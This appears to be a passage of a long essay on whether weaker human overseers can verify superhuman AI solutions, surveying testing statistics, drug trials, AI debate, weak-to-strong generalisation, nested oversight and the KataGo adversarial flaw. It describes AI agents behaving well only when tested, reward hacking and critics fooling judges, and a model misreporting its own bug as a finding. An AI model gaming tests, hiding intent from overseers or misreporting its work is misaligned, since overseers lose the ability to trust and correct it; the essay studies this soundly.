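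Chenna's program makes random changes and checks them, thousands of times. It uses no neural network and learns from no examples. So if a solution baffles or surprises an overseer, that is weak evidence that a superior mind produced it.

Researchers have had similar results with chips that use light. According to Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'*, a team including Toby Bi of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light specified what three components should do to light, and a program worked backwards to find their shapes. The components are up to 500 times smaller than earlier ones. When the team built and tested them, the mirrors, each about 11 micrometres long, reflected up to 98.5% of the incoming light.

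These chips are close to an ideal case for testing. The engineers know the physics well enough to simulate any pattern, but they lack a short explanation of what each part does. Gain, efficiency and reflected light are easy to measure, and a chip that fails on a laboratory bench wastes only time and money. Engineers can't tell from a bench measurement how a chip will behave after ten years in a hot car, but manufacturers have separate tests for that, which work on strange layouts as well as familiar ones.

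### A drug that came with an explanation

Outcomes are harder to measure in medicine, where patients differ and many get better or worse for reasons unrelated to treatment. Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is often fatal within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to nominating a candidate for preclinical work. The company then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

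The researchers had a theory of how the drug would work before any patient took it, but a good theory is not enough. Earlier drug targets for this disease had also looked promising but had not led to effective treatments.

The next trial, in China, had 71 patients. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about equal size, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Three groups took different doses of the drug for 12 weeks and the fourth took a placebo, while all continued their usual medicines. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025. Lung capacity, measured as the air a person can force out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day. It fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Blood levels of several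 substances linked to scarring also fell, which fits the theory.

The comparison with a placebo lets doctors credit the drug with some of the improvement. But with about 18 patients in each group, a few unusual ones could shift an average considerably, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that gets worse over years. The trial revealed rare side effects, including liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

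A larger trial is meant to determine whether the benefit is real. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a plan for 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient took the drug in September. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

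That is at least twice as long as it took to find the molecule. Paul Christiano's view that judging work is much easier than doing it needs some qualification here. Most of the trial is spent waiting for patients' lungs to change, which takes no special talent, so the doctors running it don't have to be as good at chemistry as the system that designed the drug. But they can't speed it up much, and if AI systems produced thousands of candidates a year, there might not be enough willing patients to test them all.

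### Three hundred trials without a failure

Even the best-designed trial will probably miss a rare failure. Suppose a solution fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 1 in 100 and n is 300, this is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.049, so the solution would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20.

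If a solution goes through 300 trials without a failure, we can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, so an overseer would need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in a million.

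If none of the 18 or so patients on one dose of rentosertib had a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about 15% of people who take that dose. Even if all 320 patients in the larger trial took the drug and none had the side effect, it could still affect nearly 1 in 100 people. This is one reason regulators keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug.

Theory can sometimes make up for a shortage of trials. In a standard test for chips used in cars, manufacturers run 231 chips from three batches at high temperature for 1,000 hours and accept no failures. On its own, this test couldn't rule out a failure rate of about 1.3%, which is far too high for brakes or steering. But engineers know a lot about how heat speeds up the ageing of a chip, so they can treat 1,000 hours at high temperature as equivalent to years of ordinary driving. They can do this without knowing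 why a particular layout works, as long as they know how its materials wear out.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Thompson's program ran about 250,000 tests, all on the same corner of the same chip. These tests did not show how a circuit would perform on the next corner, and another million in the same place would not have helped.

The difficulty is worse for a harm that could happen only once. A failure rate of 1 in 100 may be tolerable in a machine that somebody can repair, but not in a plan whose failure would destroy a country's food supply. The overseer cannot reduce the uncertainty by repeating the plan, because if its true failure rate were 1 in 100, 300 full trials would have about a 95% chance of causing the disaster at least once. The overseer has to test something less dangerous, such as one component, a simulation or a small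 version. They then need a reason to think the test resembles the full plan in the ways that matter, and finding that reason usually takes some understanding of how the plan works.

### Testing an object and testing an agent

A circuit may behave differently at 43°C, but being watched doesn't change its behavior. An agent, meaning a system that pursues goals and chooses actions based on what it observes, might notice that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends.

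An object can do something similar if its makers design it to, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The company programmed the cars to detect an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, and to run their pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. They did not need to read the software, because it could not detect that the cars were being tested this way.

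In 2026, AI models often said during tests that they thought they were being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the models would have behaved worse if they hadn't suspected a test. If a model suspects a test but doesn't say so, the testers don't get even this warning.

Making a trial of an object more realistic mostly just costs money. With an agent, realism also conflicts with safety. If a trial is safe because the money is fake or the power station is simulated, a capable agent can look for signs of this. The calculation about rare failures also becomes unreliable, because it assumes that failures occur at random. An agent waiting for a real opportunity to do harm would pass every trial, whether there were 300 or three million.

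Testing what the agent produces, instead of the agent itself, avoids part of this problem. An AI might behave differently when it is being tested, but a molecule it designed can't behave differently because the person who swallowed it is in a trial. This is a reason to prefer restricted solvers, which only hand over a design, to ones that carry out a plan themselves.

The solver might still design an object with a hidden trigger, as Volkswagen did. Surprise tests make this harder, as the coin tosses in Freivalds's test do, but they don't offer a similar guarantee of catching a program that misbehaves only on one date in one city. A small molecule has less room for such a trigger than a large program, so the overseer can reasonably demand more evidence about the program.

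### Harms that come late or cannot be undone

Even without a trigger, a molecule can do harm that appears only after a trial has ended. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 three doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a rare cancer of the vagina. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of 32 mothers in a comparison group. The harm appeared about two decades after the treatment, in the daughters of the women who had taken the drug. Researchers who followed the mothers only until they gave birth could not have found it, however many women they enrolled.

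Nobody thinks to look for some other harms, such as the damage that air conditioner refrigerants did to the ozone layer. Even measuring the ozone layer during a trial in a few houses would have revealed nothing, because the damage came from the whole world's production of refrigerants.

Some solutions also cannot be withdrawn. In 1935 Australian scientists imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released the young in Queensland to eat the beetles that were ruining sugar cane. The toads had little effect on the beetles, but they poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them. They have since spread across much of northern Australia, and nobody has found a way to remove them.

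The usual reply is to run trials in stages. A new organism could go from a sealed laboratory to a fenced field and then to an isolated island, with a pause after each step to check for problems. A trial in a fenced field of sugar cane would probably have shown that the toads were no use against the beetles, and people could have killed all the toads afterwards. Drug developers already work this way. Rentosertib was tested first in 78 healthy people, then in 71 patients, and is only now being tested in hundreds.

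This is a good reply for any solution that people can try on a small scale and then stop. It limits how much they can lose at each stage and gives slow effects more time to appear. It works less well for harms that become noticeable only when nearly everyone has adopted the solution, such as the damage from refrigerants. It doesn't work at all for a solution that has no small version, such as a message broadcast to the whole world. It also wouldn't protect people from an agent that behaved well at every stage but the last.

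Stages also take time, and the delay harms somebody. Each stage would have to last 20 years to catch an effect as slow as that of DES. Many people with pulmonary fibrosis die within five years of diagnosis, so a patient might sensibly take a drug that could turn out to be harmful after 20 years. An overseer deciding whether to release a new organism has much less reason to hurry, unless the problem the organism would solve is also getting worse.

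## Whether AI assistants can help a weaker overseer

A spider that is unsure about a can of insecticide cannot ask a slightly cleverer animal to explain it, because no animal both understands what people do with chemicals and can talk to spiders. But people overseeing a superintelligence would probably have many other AI systems, some only a little less capable than it. They could ask one system to explain another's plan, look for mistakes in it or compare it with a rival plan. Researchers call this scalable oversight because they hope it will keep working as the AI systems being overseen become more capable.

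But the overseer must then trust the assistant, and may be unable to evaluate one that is capable enough to judge the solver's work. A second assistant could check the first, but the second would also need to be checked.

AI researcher Sam Bowman describes a way to end this regress in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Every answer that people rely on should lead back to something a human fully understands, with the AI serving only as "a tool to get there". For example, an assistant reviewing a lease could point out that clause 14 lets the landlord double the rent. The tenant can read that clause and see the problem without being a lawyer, whereas they would have to trust the assistant if it only said the lease was fair.

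In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI-written criticisms helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but people also found their writing harder to criticise. AI critics sometimes report problems that don't exist, so an overseer can't judge work by the number of criticisms alone.

### Two AIs and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed making the assistant an opponent of the solver. Two equally capable AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

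Their first example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument, but a good debater would have used a stronger one if it existed.

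The judge may need to do very little. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a trillion. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a trillion. The debater also states how many primes are in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in two, and so on. After 40 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test to find out who was lying.

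In theory, perfect debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE this way, the same class that interactive proofs can settle with a single prover. A judge who just inspected a proposed answer could settle only problems in NP. So an honest debater could win on questions far beyond what the judge could answer alone, even if both debaters were much more capable than the judge.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters argued about which digit an image showed, and the judge was a simple program that received only the pixels they revealed. The judge was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters, compared with 59.4% with six random pixels.

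The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate needs evidence of this kind, and that two AIs can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody sees it. The AIs also could not settle by argument whether a new drug will cause cancer in 20 years, because neither has the evidence.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In the debate about primes, the opponent has to know which half contains the false count. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can work this out. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a liar can take advantage of this by making false claims that the opponent can't check.

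In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found several problems and changed the rules to fix them, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. According to BlueDot's audio version of the post, *Debate Update*, they had no solution to this "obfuscated argument" problem and thought it might be an important limit on debate.

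This can happen in a debate about whether the product of two 1,000-digit primes is itself prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal the factors. The liar says that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these statements must be false, but neither debater can tell which without finding the factors, which is practically impossible. The honest debater has to guess which statement to challenge at each split, and it would take about 3,300 splits to reach a single number. After one wrong guess, the liar is defending a true statement and will win.

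The honest debater could say that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a liar could say this about any long argument, including a sound one. If the judge accepts the complaint, no long argument can succeed, and if the judge rejects it, obfuscated arguments will succeed. In this example the judge could run the quick test, but few real questions have such a test.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, was an early attempt to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It designs debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the better expected result, even if it can do only a modest amount of computing and its opponent can do far more. The honest debater must be able to carry out the whole computation in steps that a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is a serious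 restriction. An AI may reach an answer in a few steps that only another AI can judge, while a version in human-sized steps would be too long for it to produce. It could break the problem into smaller and smaller parts and debate only some of them, but that would allow obfuscated arguments again.

According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the remaining problem is that the liar's strategy takes little computing, while the honest side has to solve an intractable problem to win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore removes the requirement that the honest side locate the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then choose one and say whether its probability is too high or too low. In the factor example, the estimator could say that each half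 is about equally likely to contain a factor. A prover that doesn't know where the factors are can't do any better, so it gains nothing by hiding the error.

The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Some sound arguments are not stable. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps that must all be right. If the estimator assigns each step a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all hold is only about 37%. An honest prover might therefore lose with a correct proof, and would have to look for an argument with fewer steps or with several independent reasons for the same conclusion. Rejecting a sound argument is much better for an overseer than accepting a false one, but it means rejecting some good solutions.

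### Experiments with weaker judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people usually use AI this way now, asking one model a question and deciding whether to accept the answer. When experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, judges are less accurate than with debate. Many human judges go wrong because the consultant obscures the evidence.

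The most encouraging result as of 2024 came from Akbir Khan and colleagues, who had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. The models could support their points with quotations that the judges knew to be genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and the accuracy of weaker AI judges rose from 48% to 76%.

These judges hadn't seen the story, though, and may have been able to understand it if they had. A debater can easily close that kind of gap by quoting the decisive sentence. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where a weak AI judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate still beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

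Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps a weaker judge. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Neither of the first two AIs had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong. In three of the five model pairings tested, debate raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 percentage points compared with consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, debate made no significant difference.

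Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked much less itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Letting the two sides reply to each other did not measurably improve on a single criticism.

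One of the successful judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while its debater could solve 62.5%. This is good evidence that help from a critic can be useful across a considerable capability gap. But five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the test covered only solutions that a computer could mark.

### What people learn from a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both people and AI models as judges. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate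 between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). When the researchers used weighted voting to combine the answers of several people who judged the same debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The improvement is real, but 57.6% accuracy is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. An overseer with that chance of choosing correctly between two plans for a power station should not build either. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had corrected one belief did better on a related question. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was far from statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the correction carried over.

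AI judges had mixed results. Without a prompt to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could have been chance. These models already got most of the answers right, so a debate could correct fewer mistakes and had more right answers to overturn. Although the AI judges were far more accurate than the human ones here, the mixed results are a reason to be careful about replacing human judges with AI to save money.

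### Training against a fallible judge

Developers also train AI systems by rewarding answers that a judge approves. Over thousands of rounds, a system can learn which mistakes its judge misses. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a weaker judge makes it easier.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured how much a critic helps. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the judge is another AI. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a smaller model as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself and never saw the correct answers. The researchers had an answer key, so they could tell when it was wrong.

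Without a critic, the solver won more and more of the judge's approval while its answers got worse. When the same model also played a critic, which earned a higher reward if the judge rejected the solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when it trained with the answer key.

Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Real tasks have no answer key, so developers wouldn't know when the solver had started to get worse or when to stop training.

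The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated flaws properly. They think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless somebody restricts it. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate but the critic won by making spurious objections.

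This qualifies the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false criticism beat a true solution under one set of rules, but usually didn't when there was a word limit. The people who noticed the problem and chose the limit could do so because they had the answer key. People also complain about solvers that aim to please a judge outside experiments. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

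### Weak teachers and small steps

A weak supervisor may also be able to train a strong model without judging its work accurately. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Many of the labels were wrong, but GPT-4 did not simply copy the mistakes. With an adjustment that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes the main finding as strong models consistently outperforming their weaker supervisors. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

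Burns and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap the student closed. If the teacher scored 60%, a student trained on correct labels scored 90%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels scored 75%, the last student would have closed half the gap. Students often closed at least half the gap on language tasks. They closed much less of it when predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, a task closer to what an overseer needs.

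The likely explanation is that the strong model had already learned how to do the tasks from huge amounts of human writing, and the labels only specified which task to do. A superintelligence would have no texts by superhuman authors to learn from that explain which of its plans people would approve if they understood them. It might also be capable enough to learn exactly which mistakes its teachers make and repeat them. Even if the method produces a better solver, it doesn't help an overseer decide which of the solver's answers to accept.

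A different plan is to work up to overseeing a superintelligence in small steps. People first check a system slightly more capable than they are. Once they trust it, it helps them check the next one, and so on. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this idea, which they call nested scalable oversight, using four games between an AI overseer and an AI trying to get past it. In one game the overseer judged a debate, and in another it looked for a hidden flaw in computer code.

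Engels and colleagues measured capability with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 10 points in 11 games. At that gap, even with the best choice of steps, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10% in the hidden-code game and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fell further as the supervised system became more capable.

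Small steps make each check more reliable, but they also require more checks. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, all five will succeed only about 59% of the time. Starting from a system people can judge therefore doesn't end the regress of trust, because the chance of a mistake grows with every system added. An early failure is particularly bad, since an untrustworthy assistant would then help approve all the later ones.

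The percentages depend on the games and the models, so they can't be used to predict how well people would supervise a superintelligence. The differences between the games are probably more informative. At the same capability gap, the overseer succeeded about five times as often in debate as with hidden code, so the choice of task and method can matter as much as the gap.

### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

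A much weaker Go program has exposed a serious flaw in a superhuman one. KataGo plays Go far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from the results. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could easily beat their program.

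Its strategy was to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo evaluated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. A competent human player would have seen the danger.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy by studying the program's games, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. In early 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. People had played superhuman Go programs for years without discovering the weakness, but a person could understand and use it once an AI had found it.

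The program that found the flaw was far worse at Go than KataGo, which is encouraging for overseers. An assistant may not need to match the solver's ability as long as it can search for weaknesses. But the researchers could play as many games as they liked against a copy that did not change, they could tell from the rules who had won, and losing did no harm. An overseer judging a plan to reorganise a country's food supply has none of these advantages. A thorough search would need an accurate simulation, and the flaw might lie in something the simulation left out.

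The flaw was hard to remove. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was the work of KataGo's developers, who had trained it on positions like the ones in which it lost. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new Go program built on a different type of neural network. Some worked well against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

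More than a year after people understood the flaw, they still could not produce a program without it, even though the game has exact rules. They could keep finding failures, which is useful to an overseer who wants a reason to reject a solution. But when a defended program survived the old attack, that was weak evidence of how it would do against the next one.

### Mistakes that the assistant shares

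Irving and colleagues used Go to explain why debate should work. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can let two copies of AlphaZero play on from it and see who wins. This can fail if both copies treat a vulnerable ring of stones as safe, because neither will attack it and the novice may see the wrong side win.

Suppose a solver gives 10 wrong answers in every 100 and a critic misses 30% of them, so three get through. If ten critics each missed 30% independently, almost none would get through. But if the ten critics are copies of one model and miss the same mistakes, three still get through. An overseer who saw ten approvals might then be much more confident than one who saw a single approval, without having much better evidence.

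Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six leading models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

An earlier round of the same tests shows the kind of mistake an assistant might share. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on how much they could write too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Another copy of GPT-6 Astra might well accept that conclusion, but a person who looked at a few of the empty answers would probably ask what had gone wrong.

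Language models also tend to favour their own work, which makes a model a poor judge of answers from its own copies. Researchers disagree about why, and *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews several explanations. The work may sometimes be better, but the preference remains after researchers allow for quality, and models also favour work by others in the same family. Models may prefer text that seems familiar, or recognise their own writing. They may also rate a certain style highly, and so both write in it and reward it.

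A commenter on the forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests a simpler reason. To grade an answer, a model has to work out its own answer and compare the two. Two copies of one model will often reach the same answer, so each tends to mark the other correct, as people would if they graded their own exams a week later.

The remedy depends on the explanation. If models were loyal to their makers, hiding the solver's name would help. *The Quiet Bundling* tested for such loyalty by showing two coding assistants, Claude and Codex, 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned author labels. Neither gave noticeably higher grades to code labelled as its own company's, and both slightly preferred code labelled as human. That is some evidence against loyalty, but the preference could still come from a shared style or shared errors, in which case hiding the name would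 not reduce it.

Using assistants from different developers should help more. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, a judge was more likely to give up a right initial answer than to correct a wrong one. In diverse panels, the reverse was true. But rival companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so an overseer can't assume that the models' mistakes are independent.

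Another remedy is to give the assistant evidence that does not come from the solver. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study in which 936 AI agents wrote 936 research papers over 12 weeks and reviewed one another's work. When the assessment used only the papers' text, the agents often overstated null results and overlooked errors in the code. Running the code and examining the data revealed flaws that text-only AI reviews had missed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against trusting an AI reviewer alone.

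An AI reviewer that runs the code can still misread the output, as GPT-6 Astra did. But the overseer can ask for the exact command and its result, and a second assistant or a person can rerun the command. Being able to repeat the test helps with the regress, because the overseer no longer has to choose between two opinions.

Such evidence is easiest to get when people can measure what they care about. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success against ten known kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, but public tests or automated audits could detect all ten. The paper warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the methods may harm abilities nobody measured.

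*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) expects this to be a serious obstacle if people ask AI systems to work out how to make their successors safe. Nobody can directly measure whether an AI has the goals its developers intended, so researchers use substitutes such as tests of honesty. A wrong assumption about what those tests show could affect a whole programme of research. Human scientists make such mistakes too, but they can usually correct them when something fails. Here the first clear failure might come after people had already deployed a dangerous system.
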